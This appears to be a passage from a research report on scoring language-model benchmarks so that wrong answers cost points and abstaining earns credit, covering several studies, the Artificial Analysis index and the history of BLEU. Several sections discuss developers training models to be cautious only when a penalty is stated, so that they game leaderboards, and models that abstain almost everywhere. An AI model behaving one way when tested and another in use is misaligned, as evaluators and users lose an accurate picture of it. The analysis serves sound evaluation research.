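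Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised. They chose the task and the check, used each service's default settings, and didn't equalise costs between models. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, which made one of the models tested (GPT-5) and the model that graded the answers (GPT-4.1). The check lowers one score and raises another because of the counts of right and wrong answers, not because of these choices or affiliations. But the experiment involved no training and no real leaderboard, so it shows only what the scores would encourage developers to do.

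### Do models follow the number or the wording?

An open rubric requires a model to estimate its chance of being right and abstain if that estimate is below the threshold. A model that abstains more when given the rubric may be doing this, or it may only be responding to being allowed to abstain.

Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate the two explanations. He tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

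Some decisions were inconsistent no matter how confident the model was. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, up to 40% of one model's decisions were inconsistent in this way.

Poor self-knowledge was only part of the problem. In a separate test, Moon told each model the threshold and the probability that its candidate answer was right, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule), the average was 0.037.

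These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which may explain why they followed the rule so much less closely, but size is probably not the only reason. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini with announced payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". If these payoffs are R, −β and γ, the model should answer when its probability p of being right is above (γ + β)/(R + β). The table gives this threshold and the model's PopQA results for four sets of payoffs.

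| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer only above | Share of errors withheld | Share of right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

(To count withheld errors, the researchers asked the model for its best guess after each abstention.)

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points made a large difference, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers, even though withholding them would have earned 40 times as many points. It evidently responded to the announced reward without calculating which choice would score higher.

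Penalising errors and rewarding abstention are equivalent for a test-taker who maximises expected score, but GPT-5 mini was far more sensitive to the reward. Kalai and colleagues, however, report that a small trial with error penalties gave results similar to those of their reward version. To compare models fairly, an operator would have to test several wordings, since a model could otherwise rank higher just because the wording suited it.

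### Prompts and training that make abstention more selective

Announced payoffs can still be useful as part of a longer prompt. I-CALM combines them with a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were false fell from 53% to 36%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered that share to 22%, but the model answered only 29% of the questions. With the same instruction, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered almost no questions.

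Zong and colleagues measured how well each method chose which answers to withhold by subtracting the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. They report that I-CALM scored 28.7% better on average than the strongest alternative that answered as many questions. That average combines changes of about −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and +78% for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-5 mini, asking for the model's confidence and having software withhold the least confident answers would have worked slightly better than I-CALM.

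If software applies the threshold, raising it can never produce more answers. But the software needs a reliable probability, and a correction learned on one set of questions may not suit another. Moon used TriviaQA to correct his models' self-assessments, then applied the same correction to PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, this scored worse than simply instructing the models to answer or say "I abstain".

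Developers could instead train models to follow stated thresholds. Moon trained one small model this way, using four thresholds. The model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test he had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule closely enough. A large developer could put far more work into such training if a leaderboard rewarded it.

### What a hidden penalty can measure

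Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics, which hide the penalty for wrong answers, are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A test with a hidden penalty measures how a product behaves by default, which matters to buyers.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) used a scoring rule that penalizes errors to compare three commercial systems that search a customer's documents before answering. They gave each system 1,000 documents and asked it the same 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions three times. They then deducted 4 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, and recalculated the scores with other penalties.

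The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. A system that answers only from the documents should decline these questions, so the researchers counted any answer as an error, even if it was true. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three systems.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 4 | Score at L = 9 |
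|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

When they answered, all three systems were right 97% to 98% of the time. They differed much more in when they declined to answer, which accuracy doesn't measure. Gemini ranked first on accuracy, but second at penalties of 1 and 4, and last at a penalty of 9.

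Gemini's fall to last place depends on the special rule for the 18 questions. It answered them correctly in 33 of 54 attempts, presumably from what it had learned in training. If correct answers to these questions had counted as right for all three systems, Gemini would have stayed ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9, by 0.698 to 0.665. A law firm that wants answers only from its own files might agree with the special rule, but someone who just wants the right answer wouldn't. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as an error as well as choose a penalty.

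The comparison was also uneven because the OpenAI and Gemini systems were told to decline when the documents had no answer, while CustomGPT.ai's wasn't. This makes Gemini's behaviour more striking, but it also means the OpenAI and Gemini results don't show purely default behaviour.

Questions with no available answer are useful because the tester knows in advance that the model should abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a similar method for multiple-choice tests, in which the tester removes the correct option and lets the model choose a remaining option or abstain. But a developer could learn to recognise such questions and train a model to decline them but still guess elsewhere. An operator would have to mix these questions with ordinary ones and regularly replace them.

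### Who should set the threshold?

Researchers have chosen very different penalties. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* announces 4 points for a right answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 11%, 20% or 33% sure, respectively. Do Rosario and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for their main result. In one condition of *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, which raises the threshold to 99%.

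Laboratories' own statements about good behaviour leave open how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that an ideal model would not attempt SimpleQA questions it isn't confident about, but they didn't say how confident it should be. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one but, as Kalai and colleagues note, don't specify by how much.

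The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide whether a method counts as an improvement. Şenol (2026, *When Should LLMs Abstain?*) had 11 models list the information they needed for a question, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the average rating was below 90%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, and right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%. The method gave up about two right answers for each error it removed, so it lowers the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point and raises it if the penalty is 3.

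Kalai and colleagues would accept stating an arbitrary or even random threshold, which is reasonable for testing whether models can follow a rule. It works less well for a headline score, because the operator still has to decide how much weight each threshold gets. Testing at several thresholds also costs more. The *Nature* experiment, with four models and a range of prompts, cost $2,778.56. That is affordable for an established leaderboard, but it would grow with longer tasks and more models.

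The c@1 measure avoids a fixed threshold by basing the credit for a blank answer on the system's own accuracy, but this rewards caution less in weaker systems. A general leaderboard would probably do better to publish a small range of penalties for wrong answers, such as 0, 1 and 3, and show the results for each. Readers could then see whether a model leads at every penalty or only at one, although developers could still advertise whichever result they preferred.

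### What human exams suggest

Some exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past. OpenAI's preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions and, in earlier years, the SAT, AP and GRE exams in the United States.

A common way to set an exam penalty is to make a blind guess worth nothing on average. On a question with m options, this requires a penalty of 1/(m − 1), since

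1/m − ((m − 1)/m) × 1/(m − 1) = 0.

With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 20%. A student who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested much steeper penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, so exams with the milder penalty are only partly relevant.

The preprint doesn't discuss why the American exams abandoned their penalties. One good reason would be that penalties can disadvantage cautious students. Suppose two students are each 60% sure of their answers to ten questions, and a correct answer earns one point while a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. Each answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25, or half a point, on average. If one student answers all ten questions and the other leaves them blank for fear of losing points, the first will score about five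 points more with the same knowledge. Without a penalty, a teacher can tell both students to answer everything, and the difference disappears.

Language models also differ in how readily they answer. In Moon's study, under the same stated threshold of 75%, versions of one model abstained on 48% to 70% of questions, while versions of another abstained on 5% to 6%. A penalised score therefore measures a model's readiness to answer as well as its knowledge.

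Penalising wrong answers makes a score depend on willingness to guess as well as knowledge. In exams, this is unfair to nervous candidates, who may know as much as the others and can't easily change their temperament. On leaderboards, it is largely the purpose of the penalty, because developers can retrain a model that answers too readily, and that readiness affects users as much as what the model knows. The exam comparison does support publishing, alongside the penalised score, each model's accuracy when it is told to guess, so that readers can tell ignorance from caution.

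### Would caution carry over to ordinary use?

A developer could train a model to abstain when unsure if the question states a penalty, and to guess otherwise. The model could top every leaderboard with open rubrics, but its users would see no benefit because they never mention penalties.

Models can behave very differently with and without a stated rule. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered by default, but only 1.5% when instructed to guess. It is better for a model to abstain by default and guess when told to, but the same flexibility would also allow the reverse.

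With an open rubric, a developer could still release the more honest model without losing points, but the leaderboard would give it no incentive to do so. The incentive would have to come from customers, the developer's own standards, or tests whose scoring rules are not disclosed.

Combining the two designs would therefore make sense. Questions with a stated penalty can test whether a model adjusts to the stakes, and questions without one can test its usual behaviour. A company that builds a product on a model could also put a suitable threshold in the instructions sent with every request, so that users wouldn't have to. No experiment described here has tested whether training on stated thresholds makes a model more cautious when nobody mentions them. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with stated thresholds and one without, and comparing their errors on ordinary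 questions.

### Code and long answers

Grading answers as right, wrong or abstain works naturally for a birthday but not for a biography, which can be partly right. Kalai and colleagues call the three-way division deliberately simple, and they suggest in their preprint that a long answer could count as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and the model is 97% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should decline to write the biography, although a reader might happily accept one mistake in 20.

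The model could instead leave out its most doubtful claims until the whole text passes the threshold. OpenAI's preprint refers to this when it describes the ideal response as the most useful one in which the model is at least t confident. Asked for a birthday, the model might say "sometime in autumn" rather than give an exact date. The grader would then need to decide how much credit a vague but true answer deserves, which the three categories don't cover.

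Scoring each claim separately would distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with many. If each false claim carries a penalty of 3, a claim with a 97% chance of being true is worth making, while one with a 60% chance isn't. But a model could then collect points by padding a biography with safe facts, such as that its subject was once a child. The operator would have to limit the number of claims or give more credit for the important ones, which somebody would have to identify.

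Software is harder in a different way. The preprint proposes adding confidence targets to SWE-bench. At a threshold of 75%, an agent that is 60% sure of its fix should report that it has no reliable one. Many programmers would rather see the doubtful fix with a warning, because they can review it before using it. Under the three-way rule, a fix that fails the tests loses the same number of points whether or not the agent warned about it. A better rule for code would deduct less for errors the agent had flagged, but it would also have to stop agents from flagging everything. A proper score for the agent's stated confidence could do that, since an agent that claimed to be 60% sure of every fix would lose points on the ones it should have been sure of.

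## What happened when a leading leaderboard began to count wrong answers?

Artificial Analysis began to count wrong answers in its main ranking in January 2026, a few months after OpenAI's preprint. It first built a separate test that penalizes errors, then added it to its Intelligence Index, the weighted average of benchmark results that is listed first in Google DeepMind's release table for Gemini 4. This is the closest any case comes to a test of the claim that better metrics start to matter once a widely followed leaderboard adopts them.

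### A test with a penalty of one point

The test, AA-Omniscience, came out on 16 November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy for leading models. One question requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as an abstention.

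In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite Kalai and colleagues as a reason for building the test. Its main result is a net score from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero, so a vague but true answer gets the same score as no answer.

The models get no search engine or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to an open rubric, but it leaves out the size of the penalty, so each model has to set its own confidence threshold for answering.

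Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring but consider it rare in practice, since even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions.

The AA-Omniscience results also differed from those of the Intelligence Index, which didn't yet include the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while Meta's much older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

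### From a separate test to part of the index

For its first two months, AA-Omniscience was a separate hallucination test, a kind that OpenAI expects to have little effect. In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index added AA-Omniscience, along with tests of office work and research physics. That version also dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the meta-evaluation.

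The Decoder reported that the best score on the index fell from 73 to 50. Harder tests probably explain much more of this fall than the penalty for errors does. Most developers would rather publish a rising score, but the fall didn't make laboratories abandon the index, as Google DeepMind's table shows.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes to the index since then. It gives the weights of version 4.0's four broad categories, 25% each, but not the weight of AA-Omniscience itself. From version 4.1, the index used the test's accuracy and one minus its AA hallucination rate as separate results.

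| Index version | Introduced | Weight of accuracy | Weight of one minus the AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Version 5.0 also switched to AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised set of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones.

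Most of the questions are private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that giving more weight to private tests makes it harder for laboratories to game the index. Keeping questions private should stop a model from memorising the answers, but it can't stop a developer from training a model to abstain only when it sees this kind of prompt.

### Why the AA hallucination rate can rise while errors fall

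The AA hallucination rate, h, counts wrong answers as a share only of the responses that weren't fully correct. With accuracy a and error rate i, it is

h = i/(1 − a).

The AA hallucination rate can rise even as the error rate falls, as it did between two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and an AA hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 later had an accuracy of 57% and an AA hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% wrongly. It gave fewer wrong answers because it got more questions right, but it was even less likely to abstain when it didn't know the answer.

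The measure is easy to misread. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the model's answers. When the rate is defined correctly, these figures mean that the model was wrong on about 41% of the questions.

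A very low rate isn't necessarily impressive. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for mid-September 2026 ranked MiniCPM5-1B first on this measure, with a rate of 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

### What version 5.0 pays for

The index adds

10a + 5(1 − h)

points for AA-Omniscience, out of a possible 15. A model that never answers gets 5 of them. A model that always answers, and is never partly correct, has h = 1 and needs an accuracy of 50% to match it.

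Artificial Analysis doesn't publish a confidence threshold for this rule, so the one here is derived from the company's published weights and definitions. Suppose that, on a test with n questions, a model answers one question it would otherwise have left blank.

If the answer is right, accuracy earns 10/n more points. But the answer also leaves the group of responses that weren't correct. The same number of wrong answers is now a larger share of a smaller group, so h rises and the model loses about 5h/((1 − a)n) points. If the answer is wrong, h rises by more and the loss is 5/((1 − a)n). An answer with probability p of being right therefore raises the expected score only when

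p > 1/(2(1 − a) + 1 − h).

For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% AA hallucination rate, this threshold is 1/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 59%. The table applies the version 5.0 rule to several models. Some of their results come from the older questions, so the table illustrates the rule but doesn't reproduce the models' actual index scores.

| Model | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Points out of 15 | Chance of being right above which another answer pays |
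|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 5.3 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 7.8 | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 10.3 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 6.4 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 8.4 | None |

Binary grading would set every figure in the last column to 0%, so the rule is a large change. The rule would put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test, even though Claude got 11 fewer questions right in every 100.

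Under this rule, a model that knows a lot but rarely abstains may gain nothing by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined, even if it is certain of the answer. In every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gets 57 right and 37 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other six. If it answered one of those six correctly, its higher accuracy would add 0.1 points to its score. But its AA hallucination rate would rise from 37/43 to 37/42, which would subtract 0.1 points. The same change would lower Claude Fable 5.1's score very slightly.

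Such a model can still gain by learning more. Turning a wrong answer into a right one improves both results. Turning wrong answers into blanks also helps, and it lowers the threshold for the remaining answers. The oddity affects only blanks that become right answers, which is the change a developer would hope to see in a model that had been too cautious.

Using the net score instead would have avoided this, because its threshold is 50% for every model. The methodology page doesn't explain why Artificial Analysis chose two separate results. One possible reason is that both run from 0 to 100%, whereas a net score can be negative. The threshold under the index's rule also depends on how good the model is, a weakness that c@1 shared.

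Five per cent of an index can change the order at the top. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 from AA-Omniscience. If the whole 15% had gone to accuracy, Fable would have got 1.4 points more than Carbon. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 were only one point apart on the index in Google DeepMind's table.

### How the other 85% treats a model that gives up

The rest of version 5.0 consists of eight tests, and none of them has a stated reward for abstaining.

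| Test | Task | Weight | Result of declining the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many files | 15% | Not stated |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | No credit |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research work on a computer | 15% | No credit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration | 10% | No credit |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research physics | 10% | No credit |
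| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | No credit |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office tasks across several apps | 5% | No credit |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No credit |

AA-Briefcase lets an agent abandon a task it considers impossible, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say how this affects the score. On the other seven tests, worth 70% of the index, admitting failure earns no more than a failed attempt.

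HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, prompts each model to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer, but the index uses only the share of correct answers. Claiming to be certain therefore doesn't lower a model's score.

AutomationBench-AA does discourage some recklessness. An agent's score on a task is the share of objectives it achieves, but it scores zero if it breaks a rule, such as by changing a record it should have left alone. If an agent has achieved three of five objectives, trying for a fourth could add 20 percentage points, but breaking a rule would lose the 60 it already has. Trying therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than three times as likely to succeed as to break a rule. The test rewards an agent for stopping before it breaks a rule, but only if it has already achieved at least one objective.

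Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defends treating factual questions differently from other work. It argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in tasks such as coding new features. This is reasonable when the user can easily check the result, but less convincing when an agent hands over a faulty spreadsheet as finished work, since the user then has to find the fault.

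### A legal test that gives no credit for hallucinated work

Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a test that does more than withhold credit for individual errors. Harvey LAB-AA gives an agent 120 private legal tasks, such as writing a memo or summarising a deposition from a set of case documents. Three language models judge the work against a rubric with a median of 55 criteria per task.

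Version 1.0 used the share of criteria passed as its headline score, so a memo could contain made-up information and still do well. In version 1.1, the headline score for each task is the share of judges who found that the work passed every criterion, or zero if the work contains any material hallucination.

A language model first lists possible false statements in the agent's work. Another then checks each one against the case documents and decides whether it counts as false. The models look for statements that contradict the documents, quotations that don't appear in them and specific claims about the case that have no basis in them. They don't check whether the laws and court decisions the agent cited are real, so an invented precedent might not be penalized.

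Artificial Analysis made the change after Harvey, a legal-AI company, studied what human experts preferred. When both answers were comprehensive, hallucinations were a main reason experts chose one over the other. This bears on whether voters reward bluffing, because these experts could presumably recognise a false statement about a case, while many visitors to a public voting site could not spot such errors outside their own fields.

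However, denying credit differs from penalizing errors because an agent that abandons the task also scores zero. It therefore has nothing to lose by attempting a task it is likely to get wrong. The new rule mainly affects what the agent includes in its work. The agent should leave out a doubtful claim that no criterion requires, because including it can only hurt its score. If a criterion requires the claim, omitting it fails the task anyway, so the agent might as well guess.

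### Results by model family

AA-Omniscience has been running long enough to compare successive models. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions, and the AA hallucination rate. The dates show when the results were published, which may be later than a model's release.

| Developer | Model | Date | Questions | Right | Wrong | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | v1 | 54 | 41 | 88% |
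| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | v1 | 46–56 | 13–23 | 25–52% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | v1.1 | 48 at most | 2–4 | 4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | v1 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | v1 | 57 | 37 | 86% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | v1 | 50–65 | 7–22 | 13–63% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | v1 | 36 | 31 | 48% |
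| | Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | v1 | 43 | 33 | 58% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | v1 | 46 | 20 | 36% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | v1 | 67 | 24 | 73% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | November 2025 | v1 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
| | Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | v1 | 32 at most | 12–17 | 17% |

The April figures, except the rate for Claude Opus 4.7, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Many entries are calculations from two published results. For example, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it must have answered 37% of the questions wrongly. The ranges are less certain because they depend on the published top-three lists being complete, so that a model missing from a list can't have beaten the one in third place.

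The most striking drop is from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, but the two models answered different questions. Raschka, who includes the Intelligence Index in an online gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, which allows a partial check. Its AA hallucination rate was about 73% on the old questions and 69% on the new ones, a difference that rounding alone could explain. The new questions may affect other models differently, but it would be surprising if they accounted for most of an 84-point drop at Google while barely affecting Anthropic's model.

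Changes in grading also make the comparisons less exact. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the old questions was 54% in January and 56% in April, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had replaced the model that grades the answers. It replaced the grader again in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this changed most models' index scores by less than one point. The AA hallucination rate could still have changed by much more, because it then had a weight of 4%, so a ten-point change in the rate would have moved the index by only 0.4 points.

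### Did the leaderboard cause the falls?

Google's results fit the theory best. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 than Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions, and its results appeared within four months of the test joining the index. The Gemini 4 models did better still. Google also lists the index first in its release table, so it had a reason to care about the score.

xAI's results show a similar pattern. Grok 4.20 gave at least 22 fewer wrong answers than Grok 4.

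OpenAI's results fit less well. Three months after the index changed, GPT-5.5 answered or partly answered nearly everything, yet it led the index in April 2026. The error penalty was evidently too small a part of the index to outweigh good results elsewhere. OpenAI's next flagship in the table, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate at least 20 points lower, but the test's weight in the index had also risen by then.

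Anthropic's results are the hardest to attribute to the leaderboard. When the test launched, before any developer could have trained for it, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, including 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten months later, when the test had more weight than ever, Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher rate. But its error rate was only a few points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, because it also answered far more questions correctly.

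This leaderboard is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a laboratory to build a cautious model. Demand from commercial customers, internal safety goals and better training methods could all have reduced errors. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which led Artificial Analysis to build the test, may also have persuaded laboratories directly. If so, the leaderboard and the models would have changed together even if neither had affected the other.

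#### Were right answers lost?

If developers had responded by making models abstain more, we would expect accuracy to fall somewhat. Grok 4.20 answered at least seven fewer questions per 100 correctly than Grok 4. Greater caution could explain this, or Grok 4.20 may have known less.

On the same set of questions, Gemini 4 Argon gave at least ten fewer right answers per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, and at most three fewer wrong ones. Despite its record-low AA hallucination rate, Argon earns at most about 9.6 points on this part of the index, compared with Carbon's 10.3. If Google was trying to maximise its index score, Argon's extra caution was a poor way to do it.

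Accuracy doesn't have to fall, though. Carbon got more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro had on the older set, with about an eighth as many errors. GPT-5.5 also made fewer errors than GPT-5, but entirely by knowing more, since it left only about 6% of questions without a definite answer, compared with 12% for GPT-5. A developer that can afford to train a more knowledgeable model may prefer to do so, because that raises its scores on every other test as well.

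#### Does the caution appear elsewhere?

Epoch AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the leaderboard may not have made models more cautious on tests run by other people. On AA-Omniscience, the model left at least a fifth of the questions blank or only partly answered. When Epoch gave it only the questions from SimpleQA Verified, it declined 2% of them.

The two tests differ in difficulty, and Google's models do well on SimpleQA, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been uncertain less often there. The prompts also differ. Artificial Analysis tells models that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, while Epoch's original prompt had no such instruction. The model may have become better at following the instruction without becoming more cautious in ordinary use.

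Models can also rank differently on different benchmarks. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 was near the top of AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5.2 was not among the three leaders that DeepLearning.AI named. But on HalluHard, GPT-5.2 produced slightly fewer hallucinations than Claude Opus 4.5 when neither model could search the web.

Artificial Analysis could learn more by running its questions with and without the instruction to abstain, on models released before and after January 2026. If the newer models made fewer errors only with the instruction, the index would mainly have led developers to make models follow that instruction. If they also made fewer errors without it, the improvement would be more useful, but it couldn't be attributed to the leaderboard alone, because other things also changed that year. Records of how a laboratory chose between versions of a model could help separate those causes.

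## How do research communities replace an entrenched measure?

Artificial Analysis could add an error penalty to its index without asking anyone because it owns the index, but no one has that control over accuracy as a measure. Machine translation researchers had a similar problem with their standard score, BLEU. They have criticised it for most of the time it has been in use and proposed more than a hundred alternatives, yet nearly all the papers in a 2024 count still reported it.

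### A score that counts matching words

BLEU dates from 2002. It compares a system's translation with a human translation, called the reference, and counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that the two share. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the system's sequences of each length that also appear in the reference, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. If the translation has c words and the reference has r words, B is e^(1 − r/c) when r is greater than c, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

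Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take the tablets with milk", and two systems translate the same sentence.

| Translation | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The patient should take the tablets with milk | The opposite | 61 |
| Milk must be avoided when taking these pills | Correct | 0 |

The first translation leaves out only the word "not", so it keeps most of the reference's word sequences. The second shares just one word with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where scoring errors like this partly cancel out. Once someone has written the references, computing the score takes almost no work.

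### How firmly BLEU held the field

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing the quality of at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% reported no other general measure of quality and no human evaluation. The share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, so researchers were depending on it more heavily at the end of the decade.

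Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 alternative metrics and showed that they agreed better with human judgments. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, and only RIBES and chrF appeared in more than two.

Of the 108 new metrics, 79 came from the metrics tasks run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In these tasks, teams submit ways of scoring translations, and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings. This gave researchers a regular, public test of which metrics worked, but most authors didn't adopt the ones that did well.

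### Cases where BLEU picked the wrong system

Marie and colleagues rescored the leading entries in WMT's 2020 news task with BLEU and with chrF, which matches sequences of characters instead of words. For Japanese to English, BLEU put a system called NiuTrans ahead of one called Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 26.6 to 25.5. The gap was statistically significant and large enough that most papers would treat it as clear evidence of a better system. But chrF put Tohoku-AIP-NTT slightly ahead, and so did the human judges. For Chinese to English, chrF and the human judges both ranked a system called Volctrans above the BLEU leader, which it trailed by 0.3 BLEU points.

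Two examples can't show how often BLEU misleads. Marie and colleagues accept that it is a valid metric when researchers use it properly, but they object to using it alone.

Evaluating a metric is also difficult. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that the usual method is very sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine good systems and one very bad one enter a competition. Any metric that gives the bad one a much lower score will seem to agree with human judges, even if it ranks the other nine at random. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared systems in pairs. They counted how often a given gain in a metric would lead researchers to accept an improvement that human judges couldn't see, or to reject one that the judges could see.

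### The comparisons that kept BLEU in place

Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers stayed with BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones, and because differences in BLEU felt easier to interpret than differences in an unfamiliar score. Competing laboratories have the same reasons to keep a fixed scoring rule.

But BLEU scores from different papers were often not comparable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier work and compared them with their own, even though BLEU depends on how a researcher splits the text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. When Marie and colleagues processed one system's output in different common ways, its score rose from 25.5 to as much as 27.8 without any change in the translation. That 2.3-point gain is about twice the gap between NiuTrans and Tohoku-AIP-NTT.

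A single sentence can also distort a BLEU score. When the same researchers replaced one sentence of a system's output with one word repeated 10,000 times, the score fell by 6.8 points. A significance test correctly showed no real difference between the two versions, but most papers after 2016 didn't include such a test.

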